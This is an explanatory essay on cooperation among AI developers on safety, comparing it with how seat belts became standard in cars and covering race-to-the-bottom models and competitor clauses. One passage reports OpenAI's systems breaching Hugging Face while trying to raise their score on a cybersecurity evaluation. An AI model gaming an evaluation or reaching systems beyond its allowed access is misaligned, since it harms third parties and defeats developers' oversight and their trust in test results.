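# Cooperation among AI developers on safety, and the comparison with seat belts

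## What is the argument for cooperating on safety?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete for customers, staff and investment. Safety work takes time and money that a rival might instead spend on getting ahead. One proposed remedy is for the companies to all agree to take the same precautions and keep competing on everything else.

Car makers compete on price, speed and comfort, yet every new car has seat belts. A maker loses no sales by fitting them, because no rival can sell a cheaper car without them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study of how the state might govern advanced AI, points out that belts do not stop a car from carrying people from one place to another, and that the American laws requiring them neither made American car makers less competitive than foreign ones nor made cars unaffordable. If some AI precautions are like that,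 AI companies could treat them as a cost that they all bear and do not compete on.

Writers on AI have drawn quite different lessons from the seat belt comparison. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) emphasises that Volvo let its rivals use its three-point belt, and wants tax credits, government purchasing and prizes to bring about a similar "Volvo moment" in AI. *Towards guardrails, not guidelines*, a policy statement from the AI company Imbue, stresses that belts took decades to become standard, and concludes that AI needs laws. The essay *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) focuses on how car makers resisted the requirement, calling it premature at every step. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) adds that cars became safe only once drivers were trained as well, and calls for people who use AI to be trained too. The most hostile use of the comparison is in *Unsafe at any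 AUC* (2026). Car makers once framed safety as a matter of roads and drivers, which kept the design of the car out of the discussion until the campaigner Ralph Nader put it back. The paper makes a similar criticism of the AI industry, and argues that "AI safety" should focus on harms that already fall on marginalised people.

Only OpenMined's *Autonomous Driving’s Seat Belt Moment* comes close to the idea of rivals helping one another, but it is about self-driving cars. It uses Volvo's patent to discuss how their makers might share inventions that save lives. Most of the other sources are about what governments should do. That fits the history, since American cars all got seat belts because federal law required them. The comparison therefore supports a mandatory common minimum more readily than a voluntary one.

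### Who would cooperate, and on what

In this debate, a developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, though there is no agreed list of them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) identifies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the most vocal major developers. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI belongs with them because *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the leaders who called for slower development in September 2026. All six companies are American, and proposals for cooperation usually treat developers in China as a separate problem for governments. The stakes are highest if any of these companies develops transformative AI, which would change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

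A safety practice is anything a developer does to lower the risk from its models. Among the practices that could play the role of the seat belt, testing for dangerous abilities has the widest support, such as checking before release whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Many developers already publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the abilities they test for and the safeguards each one triggers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Amodei have each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three support independent testing and a body led by the United States but disagree about the government's role. By September, leaders from the three companies were discussing an industry standards body that would test models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs'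 safety pledges still don't solve*.

Securing the model files is another candidate for cooperation. The files contain the trained model, so a thief who copies them can run it without the developer's safeguards. Customers never see this work, so a developer that skimps on it saves money without losing sales, at least until a theft becomes public.

Developers could also report incidents to one another or to a regulator. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described how OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every developer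 should act as if this one had happened to it. A developer can do that only if it learns what went wrong.

The comparison with seat belts fits some of these practices better than others. Guarding files changes nothing that a customer would notice, but testing can delay a release, which a company in a race fears.

### The case that three OpenAI researchers made in 2019

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, worked out the argument at length in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They began by observing that firms in most industries have good reasons to sell reasonably safe products. Buyers avoid dangerous goods, courts make firms pay for harm, and regulators set rules. Their first claim is that each of these pressures is weaker for AI.

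Market pressure makes firms build safer products only if buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones. Buyers cannot inspect a complex AI model, just as they cannot inspect aviation software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor plan if some failures are irreversible. Even the developer may misjudge its own system, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input.

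Liability works less well for externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside the sale, so the seller does not count them. When a court buys software that scores defendants for risk, a biased score hurts the defendant, not the court. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to one company. A catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer can pay, and since a firm can lose no more than it owns, it has little financial reason to care about damage beyond that amount.

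Askell and colleagues thought regulation was hard to get right. Regulators know less than the companies, companies can move abroad, and rules written after a problem appears may come too late for systems that act faster than people. Badly designed rules could raise the risk. They added that if progress came in one sudden leap, market feedback and lawsuits would do little to encourage care. Measures that work in advance would then matter more, such as international oversight and self-regulation (rules that an industry writes and applies to itself, with or without government backing).

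Competition further weakens these already weak incentives. If the developer that comes first gains the most, a developer can get ahead by cutting its safety work, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. Developers that keep cutting safety in response to one another are in a race to the bottom. Drug companies also profit from speed, but Askell and colleagues argue that law, regulation and the market have raised the "bottom" in that industry to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept.

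A race to the bottom is a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Here, a developer cooperates if it keeps up an agreed level of safety practice, and it remains free to compete on everything else. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, says that developers cooperate "not by ceasing to compete but by taking appropriate safety precautions". The post's car example is brakes rather than seat belts, and its point is that people would not pay much for a car without brakes. Askell and colleagues admit that a clean split between cooperating and not cooperating is too simple, because companies can invest more or less, fall short without meaning to, and disagree about whether someone has broken the agreement.

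The paper offers four strategies for making cooperation more likely:

- Correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do, and make it widely known that rivals share the same worries.
- Work together on research and engineering problems of common use, for instance shared benchmarks or methods for proving that a system behaves as intended, within the limits of antitrust law.
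- Open more of the development process to outsiders, by explaining decisions about release, admitting visitors to the lab or paying people who find flaws.
- Reward high standards and penalise low ones, through praise and criticism, money, law, or perks such as early access to new computing hardware.

The argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that being first brings a large advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be false, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and often do better. They describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. The second assumption is that many developers would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. Askell and colleagues present this as a belief, and they worked for one of the developers in question.

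### Five premises

Put as generally as possible, the case for cooperation needs five things to be true.

1. Competition lowers safety below the level that developers themselves prefer.
2. Each developer would rather that all were careful than that none were.
3. Experts can specify practices that actually reduce the risk.
4. Someone can check whether developers follow those practices, and can make it costly not to.
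5. The gain in safety outweighs what the public loses when rivals limit competition between them.

Not everyone in the industry accepts that competition lowers safety. In *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*, an article for a Korean news site, 정 (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to build safe AI. Zuckerberg does not object to independent evaluation, but he opposes a single pace and set of rules for the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but also describes a "Race to the Top", in which developers compete on safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and Amodei says those companies then take much more interest in that practice.

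A race to the top is close to the opposite of the seat belt idea. Carmakers don't compete on belts because they all offer the same thing, whereas a developer in a race to the top gains by being safer than its rivals. The two could work in sequence, with one company inventing a practice and the rest later adopting it as standard. But the LessWrong essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that competitive pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. When a single careless developer could put everyone at risk, the danger depends mostly on the least careful company.

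The argument assumes that developers would rather all be careful than none be careful. This shared preference does not produce cooperation by itself, because each developer may still like best of all to be the only one cutting corners. Askell and colleagues expect the preference because if all developers cut safety equally, each ends up in roughly the same competitive position with a more dangerous product. A company that thinks the danger is slight lacks this reason to want everyone to be careful. Altman told Fortune that the industry needs to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. Such statements fit the premise, but they are weak evidence for it because they are easy to make.

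The evidence is mixed on whether effective safety practices exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Arbel is more pessimistic, and concludes that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point belt, because scores on many safety benchmarks rise simply as models become more capable, and progress in capability can be mistaken for progress in safety. Both can be right, since ordinary precautions may prevent the kinds of accident that have already happened, but nobody yet has a reliable way to protect people from a far more capable model with goals its developer did not intend. An agreement could start with the precautions, but it would then cover only part of the risk.

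Compliance is harder to check for AI developers than for carmakers, because anyone can see whether a car has seat belts, but outsiders cannot see how a company trains its models or guards its files. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each developer with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has committed to doing this without waiting for others. Evaluators could discover a breach this way, but their access alone would not create a penalty for it.

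The argument needs its last premise because agreements between rivals often hurt the public. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem, since the companies would all gain by ending it, but their customers would then pay more. Antitrust law exists to prevent that kind of cooperation. Safety differs because the harm from too little of it falls largely on outsiders. Even so, Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* argues that regulators should expect companies to collaborate on safety, but warns that the collaboration could mask an anticompetitive alliance. A more hopeful argument in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, is that developers could design for safety together and still compete on their particular strengths. How much the public would lose depends heavily on what the companies agree about.

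### Practices and pace

Agreeing on practices is different from agreeing on pace. Under an agreement on practices, a developer may advance as fast as it likes if it does the tests and guards the files. An agreement on pace would deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities. Its counterpart on the road would be a speed limit, which drivers notice on every journey, unlike a seat belt.

Public discussion in 2026 often treated cooperating on safety and slowing development as the same thing. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on one Saturday in September. Researchers at AI labs had already declared, in a statement that Fortune (2026) covered in July, that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately, and had asked the US government to support an international effort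 to develop them. Anthropic had also said, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A conditional slowdown of this kind applies the 2019 paper's sense of cooperation to speed, and it requires much more of a company than a common testing standard does.

Amodei's essays distinguish safety practices from the pace of development. The September essay lists common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress as separate things for developers to coordinate on, and notes that some of the coordination useful for pacing is legally difficult without government support. Three of the five principles for legislation in the November essay concern practices: risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two are speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the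 field as a whole.

The distinction between a safety practice and a slowdown is less clear for pacing, which Amodei explains as making sure that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm the models are safe, without halting training. A rule that no model goes on sale until evaluators have finished is a safety practice in form, but whether it also slows the field depends on how long the evaluators take.

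## How did seat belts become standard in cars?

All American car makers eventually fitted seat belts, but it took almost twenty years from the first factory-fitted belt. For much of that time, they disagreed about whether cars should have belts at all.

Nash Motors was the first carmaker to install seat belts, putting them in 40,000 cars in 1949. A year later, it found that drivers had used only 1,000 of them. Some customers cut the belts out with razor blades, according to Time's *The Belts Have Fastened*. Other companies took this as evidence that the public did not want belts.

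*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US road safety agency, describes how researchers at Cornell University collected detailed crash reports from police and doctors. In 1954 they found that being thrown clear of a car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, though most people believed it would save them. Medical associations began asking car makers to fit belts voluntarily, and by the end of 1955 some doctors wanted federal regulation instead.

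Car makers first cooperated on belts by paying for Cornell's research. Ford offered money in 1955, but the project's director refused it because support from a single company might make the findings look biased. Chrysler then matched Ford's grant, but General Motors (GM) declined to contribute. Ford and Chrysler covered half of the project's budget through 1957.

In the same year, the industry came close to a joint position against belts. The Automobile Manufacturers Association, the carmakers' trade body, set up a committee under GM's safety engineer. The committee's report concluded that belts were not essential for safe driving, that engineers could not ethically recommend them, and that carmakers could not legally justify offering them even as an option. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the association never released it. If they had accepted it, the industry would have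 shared a bad safety policy.

### Ford's 1956 safety package

Ford had already run its own comparison of 81 crashed cars with belts and 81 without, matched by make, weight, speed and type of accident, and found about 60 percent less injury with belts. Its 1956 models came standard with stronger door latches, a safer steering wheel and a safer mirror. Belts were optional, as was padding for the instrument panel and sun visors. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, promoted the package heavily, and about a third of a $21.8 million advertising budget went to safety.

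Cost was one reason for leaving belts optional. Ford expected to sell 1.5 million cars. At $5 a belt and five belts a car, fitting belts to all of them would have cost more than $37.5 million, and most buyers knew little about seat belts.

Later writers give the price to the buyer as either $9 or $27, and both are correct because the $27 included padding. The dealers' price lists in *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*, a collector's website, show padding alone at $18 and padding with two front belts at $27, so the belts added $9. The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design* (1956), a museum record of the sales brochure, also gives $9 for the belts. Ronan gives slightly lower prices from just before the launch, $16 and $25, which also differ by $9. Ronan's other figure, about $30 for an installed pair, is harder to reconcile with these,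 though dealers did charge $12 for the labour.

Writers also disagree about how many people bought the belts. The share of Ford's customers was probably between 11 and 14 percent, since Ford counted one buyer in seven and another count that Ronan cites is 11.2 percent of 1956 models. The 2 percent figure in circulation is much too low. Demand may have been higher than sales, because Ford ran short of belts. McNamara told Congress that suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month had orders for 1,000 a day. For comparison, only 4 percent of Ford's customers had ordered power steering in its first year. Across the whole industry, Ronan estimates that 5 to 7 percent of 1956 car buyers ordered belts.

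Ford nevertheless dropped the campaign. Chevrolet had pulled ahead in sales, and in January 1956 Ford's management told its publicity staff to go back to promoting performance and styling. Car makers concluded that safety does not sell, and in 1963 Time was still reporting that Ford gave up because the public did not respond. The sales figures do not support this. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, but the industry's fell by 26.6 percent, and Ford's market share rose slightly. Chevrolet also had a restyled car that year, while Ford's had hardly changed. Some Ford officials believed that the campaign had sold 200,000 extra cars, but Ford's market share changed too little to suggest a large effect in either direction.

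Ralph Nader and other critics of the industry gave another explanation for Ford's retreat. They said GM executives had pressed Ford to stop because the executives thought talk of crashes put people off driving. If so, the carmakers cooperated to end competition on safety. This account fits GM's known views, but it comes mostly from people campaigning against the company.

While the campaign lasted, it changed what rivals sold. GM had said it would not offer belts, but by late autumn 1955 it was offering them. However, no binding standard specified what a belt had to withstand. The trade association had opposed a project to write a national standard, calling it premature. The number of companies making belts rose to 125. When Consumers Union tested 39 brands early in 1956, two-thirds failed, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac sold as options.

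Ronan argues that Ford's reversal delayed belts by ten years and caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. That number is far too high because it depends on belts halving road deaths from the start, which could have happened only if nearly everyone wore them. AAA Northeast's *A Seat Belt History Timeline* puts use at between 11 and 14 percent in the early 1980s, more than a decade after belts became compulsory equipment.

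### What Volvo gave away

The belts Ford sold crossed only the lap. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed a belt that crossed the lap and chest and attached at three points. Volvo introduced it in 1959, at first only in cars for its home market, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. By 1963 every Volvo had front belts, and the company decided to let other makers use the design for free. Popular accounts, including Arbel's, date that decision to 1959.

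Bohlin's patent was probably less of an obstacle to rivals than the story implies. Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had patented a three-point belt in 1955, and according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, it was not certain that Bohlin would get a patent. By opening the design, Volvo spared other makers a licence fee and the risk of a lawsuit, but this did not oblige them to fit the belt, and American makers were slow to do so. They installed separate lap and shoulder belts from 1968 and began to switch to three-point belts only in the mid-1970s.

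Volvo's data may have mattered more than its patent. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which found that the belt reduced the risk of injury or death by up to 75 percent. Lemelson-MIT credits the study with helping persuade the American government, and several others, to require shoulder belts. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* claims that Bohlin's design has saved many hundreds of thousands of lives. Most of those people were presumably in cars made by other companies, many of which were legally required to install the belts.

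### From state laws to federal standards

State legislatures acted before Congress. Wisconsin required belts in new cars from the 1962 model year. By 1963, six states and the District of Columbia had passed such laws and 30 more states had bills pending, Time reported. Studebaker had just made belts standard, and every other American maker sold them as an option. Belt sales were double the previous year's rate, so drivers had clearly become more willing to buy them since 1949. The industry expected belts to be standard on all cars by 1965. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to customers and how much to the state laws, since both gave makers reason to install belts.

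Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, accused car makers of resisting safer design. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act the following year, and the first federal standards took effect on January 1, 1968. They required new cars to have a belt at every seat and a shoulder belt for the outer front seats.

Officials could build on existing standards. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a review for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the first rules on steering columns to requirements for cars that the government bought for its own use and to recommendations from the Society of Automotive Engineers. Before these rules took effect, every car that GM, Chrysler and American Motors built in North America in the 1967 model year had a steering column that collapsed on impact.

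Car makers did not always add safety equipment before it was required. Head restraints, which protect the neck when another car hits from behind, were in only 3 percent of 1967 cars and 12 percent of 1968 cars. A federal standard took effect midway through the 1969 model year, and the share jumped to 88 percent. This is some of the clearest evidence of how a mandate affected car makers, because little else is likely to have changed so much in one year.

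### Getting people to wear them

The federal standard required cars to have seat belts but did not require people to wear them. New York was the first state to do that, starting in December 1984. Between 1984 and 1987, 29 states adopted such laws, and belt use grew faster in those years than at any other time, according to AAA Northeast. By 2017, belt use was about 90 percent.

In a shorter paper with the same title as the 2015 review, Kahane estimates that seat belts saved 329,715 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. That is more than half of his estimate of 613,501 lives saved by all the safety technology in cars and light trucks.

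NHTSA makes these estimates by working backwards from recorded deaths. It first compares crashes in cars built just before and just after a model gained a technology, to find what share of deaths the technology prevents. Suppose belts prevent half of the deaths in a certain kind of crash, and 100 people died in such crashes with their belts on. NHTSA would then infer that another 100 survived because of their belts. Kahane calls this "a leap of faith", since nobody can identify those 100 people. To calculate the totals, NHTSA also assumes that people would have driven just as much, and in the same way, in more dangerous cars.

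| Year | Share of people wearing belts | Lives saved that year by all vehicle safety technology (Kahane) |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 14% | 4,248 |
| 1993 | 66% | 13,902 |
| 2005 | 82% | 29,936 |
| 2012 | 86% | 27,621 |

The timing helps separate the effect of the federal standards from that of the state belt-wearing laws. Before the federal standards, safety technology saved fewer than 1,000 lives a year. The number rose to about 4,000 by 1978, as newer cars replaced older ones, and then stayed near that level for six years while belt use declined. It rose from 4,835 to more than 11,000 between 1984 and 1988, as states passed belt-wearing laws. Airbags and other inventions account for part of the later growth, but few cars had airbags in the mid-1980s.

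### Two agreements between car makers

American car makers never made an industry-wide deal to fit seat belts. The closest they came was agreeing to add anchor points, where owners could attach belts, from the 1962 model year. Two agreements about other equipment show more about what coordination can do.

In 1955, car makers responded to smog by signing a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls. This resembles Volvo's sharing of its seat belt patent, but it has the drawback that a maker gains little by inventing first when its rivals get the invention immediately, and none falls behind if they all wait.

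In 1969 the US government sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying other people's patents on them. According to Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the government also alleged that the carmakers finally acted only because outside companies had developed similar devices, and that they used their agreement to limit what they paid those companies for patents. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would inhibit joint work on pollution.

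After eight months of negotiation, the two sides agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. A Department of Justice copy of the later, modified version dates the original to October 29, 1969. According to a summary in an environmental law reporter, ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the decree's main terms prohibited the makers from sharing confidential information about their emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards.

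Because the makers settled, no trial tested whether they had held the technology back. Twenty-two states and other plaintiffs later sued over what they called a 16-year conspiracy, but an appeals court dismissed their suits, according to ELR's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). In an earlier ruling in the same litigation, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the judge noted that the plaintiffs were not trying to prove any specific delay. The case is a good reason to look carefully at private agreements between rivals to share safety technology, but it does not establish how much the makers' agreement delayed clean cars.

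The other agreement had a better outcome. In 2016, car makers began pledging to put automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent, on nearly all their new light vehicles in the United States. Twenty companies eventually made the pledge to NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The target date was September 1, 2022, which in practice meant equipping at least 95 percent of the vehicles produced from then until August 31, 2023.

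The technical requirement was modest. According to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles*, a car had to slow by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 mph to 15 mph before hitting the obstacle would therefore pass.

The makers reported their own progress each year. NHTSA (2020) published these results and named the ten makers that had finished early. Consumer Reports, a group that tests products for buyers, helped track the pledges, according to the Cars.com article *IIHS, Consumer Reports*. At that point five of the 20 makers were still below half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Some of them then moved quickly. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Chrysler cars, went from 43 percent to more than 95 percent in a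 single year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). The last five makers, including GM, met the target in the final production year, and IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) confirmed that all 20 had kept their promise.

Some makers would surely have installed the brakes anyway. The late rush suggests that the deadline mattered for others, though nobody can know for certain what they would have done without it. The pledge made a weak version of the technology nearly universal. In 2024, NHTSA adopted a binding rule that requires a much stronger one. The rule gave makers until September 2029 to ensure that new cars can avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and can detect pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight.

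### Crash-test ratings

Public ratings led carmakers to compete on safety without agreeing to. In 1956 a buyer who cared about safety largely had to trust Ford's advertising, which included brochures comparing crashed Fords with crashed Chevrolets. Since 1979 NHTSA has published safety information on new cars from its own test programme, and IIHS also tests and rates cars. A maker whose car does badly risks losing customers to one whose car does well, so it has a reason to improve regardless of what its rivals do and does not need to trust them.

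Kahane counts improvements that carmakers made in connection with NHTSA's frontal crash tests among the technologies that saved lives, even though no rule required these improvements. But the evidence is fairly narrow and covers only cars without airbags. NHTSA had not found a similar effect in light trucks and vans by 2015, and had not yet evaluated the frontal ratings of cars with airbags or any of the side-impact ratings. The tests also measure the danger to people inside the car, usually including the buyer, so ratings would probably do less to make buyers pay for the safety of strangers.

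### Which force did the most?

Laws did the most to get car makers to install seat belts and drivers to wear them. By 1963, fourteen years after Nash's attempt, only about one American car in eight had belts, some of them because of state laws. The federal standard then put belts in every new car, but most people didn't wear them until states required it.

The record is more mixed for safety features that work without any action by the driver. Kahane credits devices such as collapsing steering columns and stronger door locks with saving 231,039 lives by 2012, and carmakers had introduced several of them before any federal standard applied. Competition also gave lawmakers a belt design they could require. Ford showed that a fair number of people would pay for belts, and Volvo put a better design into production and collected evidence that it worked.

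Coordination between carmakers contributed least to making seat belts standard. Carmakers jointly paid for half of Cornell's research for a few years, and they very nearly issued a joint statement that belts were not worth having. The braking pledge went better, but the carmakers did not act alone. They made the pledge to a regulator and to the insurers' research institute, the target was a percentage that anyone could understand, and the public could read each year which companies had met it.

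## Why might competition make developers less careful than they want to be?

A developer without rivals would still do some safety work, because accidents would lose it money and customers. The case for cooperation starts from the claim that competition makes developers do less of this work than they would like.

Askell and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows:

1. Safety work has a cost. A developer pays for testing and research, and may also have to sell a worse product or give up a profitable one. A speed limit makes a self-driving car safer but slower, and a company that fears misuse may decide not to build some kinds of facial recognition at all.
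2. Being first pays. The leader can patent its inventions or keep them secret, win customers who would find it costly to switch later, and get scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else.
3. One developer moves money from safety to speed. Its own chance of finishing first rises, and everyone else's falls.
4. The others cut their safety work to recover their places, which gives the first developer a reason to cut again.

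Competing developers can keep cutting safety work until winning is barely worth it. A developer might even release a system it thinks is worse than no system, because it expects a rival to release something even worse.

Competition can make developers less careful than they want to be even when safety work has commercial value, as long as a dollar spent on it speeds up development less than a dollar spent elsewhere. That is probably true of guarding the model files, but less clearly true of making a model follow instructions reliably, because customers want that too.

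Askell and colleagues were not sure that being first is an advantage. A latecomer can copy the leader's research and see what customers want and what regulators allow before it commits its money. In some races, the best tactic may be to follow closely behind the leader. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies would keep trying to stay ahead of one another. Speed would still be valuable while the gap was small, but a company far ahead would gain little by giving up safety for speed.

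Askell and colleagues also assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They think this assumption is false, and they warn that treating companies as if it were true can make them behave that way.

### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already put a similar mechanism into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and four quantities decide what happens:

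- **Skill.** Each team draws its skill at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than taking risks.
- **Safety level.** Each team chooses a number, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- **Chance of disaster.** A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
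- **Enmity.** A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards other teams. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach one by each cutting safety a little in response to the others.

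Suppose µ is 2, enmity is 1 and nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. Two teams both start with complete safety. If one of them lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins now carries an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety level.

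With five teams, the same cut in safety still gains a team 0.005, but the extra risk loses it only 0.002 because it would have won only a fifth of the time, so each team benefits from cutting. Winning becomes worth less as safety falls, and the teams stop cutting when their safety level reaches 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. In general, when nobody knows any team's skill, the safety level is µ/(*en*), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams.

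The model has similar formulas for teams that know only their own skill, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ still at 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

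Lower enmity always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, teams' knowledge of each other's skill adds to the danger. When everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, but its safety level depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and enmity is 1. The second team gets nothing if it loses, so it would give up all its precautions if that let it win. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2 to stay in front, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could be completely safe.

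When teams know only their own skill, weak teams take the most risks because they expect to lose. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but here it reduces the danger if µ is high enough, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak.

This result does not support keeping safety work secret, because the teams in the model learn about one another's skill and cannot make safety promises that others could check. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust, and they suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree to be safer than they would be at equilibrium. The model also has no customers, courts or regulators, so its percentages are not forecasts. It is more useful for showing that races are worst when they are crowded, hostile and close.

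### Is competition the cause, or harm to outsiders?

In an online discussion of an essay on AI governance by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, one reader argued that competition is the wrong thing to blame. The reader said that competition often rewards safety, because people pay extra for safer cars and baby products, and companies advertise their products' safety. When competition does lead companies to leave out a precaution, it is usually because customers think it adds too little for its price. According to the reader, AI is different because of externalities, and its safety would not be a big problem if advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers.

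One comment in the discussion argued that car makers left out seat belts because customers didn't want them, and cited the claim that only 2 percent of Ford's buyers paid for belts. Ronan's history of seat belts gives figures of about 11 and 14 percent, so the 2 percent claim is weaker evidence than it seems. The low use of belts after the federal standard supports the comment better.

Dafoe replied that the reader was using "safety" to mean the safety of customers, which helps to sell a product. Dafoe meant the safety of the developer and perhaps the world, especially any aspect of safety that does not help a company win. Competition gives companies no reason to invest in those aspects.

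Dafoe measures competitive pressure by how much a company's chance of winning rises when it puts in more effort and its rival does not. Extra effort changes that chance little if the contest is mostly luck, or if the company is far ahead or far behind. When two companies are nearly even, a small extra effort can decide the race, so both put more into winning and less into everything else, including safety.

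Dafoe thinks competition can make developers less careful than they want to be even when the only danger is to the company itself. He compares this to an auction in which everyone pays what they bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. The bidders harm nobody outside the auction, but they waste money trying to outbid one another because each ignores how their bid lowers the others' chances. Danger to the public makes the problem much worse.

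The race model supports Dafoe's point. At an enmity of 1, a losing team gets nothing whether the winner succeeds or causes a disaster. The teams still cut their precautions, even though a disaster would leave only the winner worse off.

The choice of remedy depends on who is right. If harm to outsiders were the whole problem, a law that made developers pay for that harm could solve it, and developers would gain little from an agreement with each other. If Dafoe is right, developers also need protection from the pressure they put on one another, and an agreement could provide it. Both problems probably exist in AI, since a serious accident would hurt the developer as well as many other people.

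### Competitor clauses

Developers have written some of this reasoning into their safety frameworks as competitor clauses, which let a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have one, but the three clauses work quite differently.

OpenAI's clause, added to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, allows the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival develops or releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to a shorter version in OpenAI's announcement,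 "we may adjust our requirements".

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The April 2025 version still appears to be in force.

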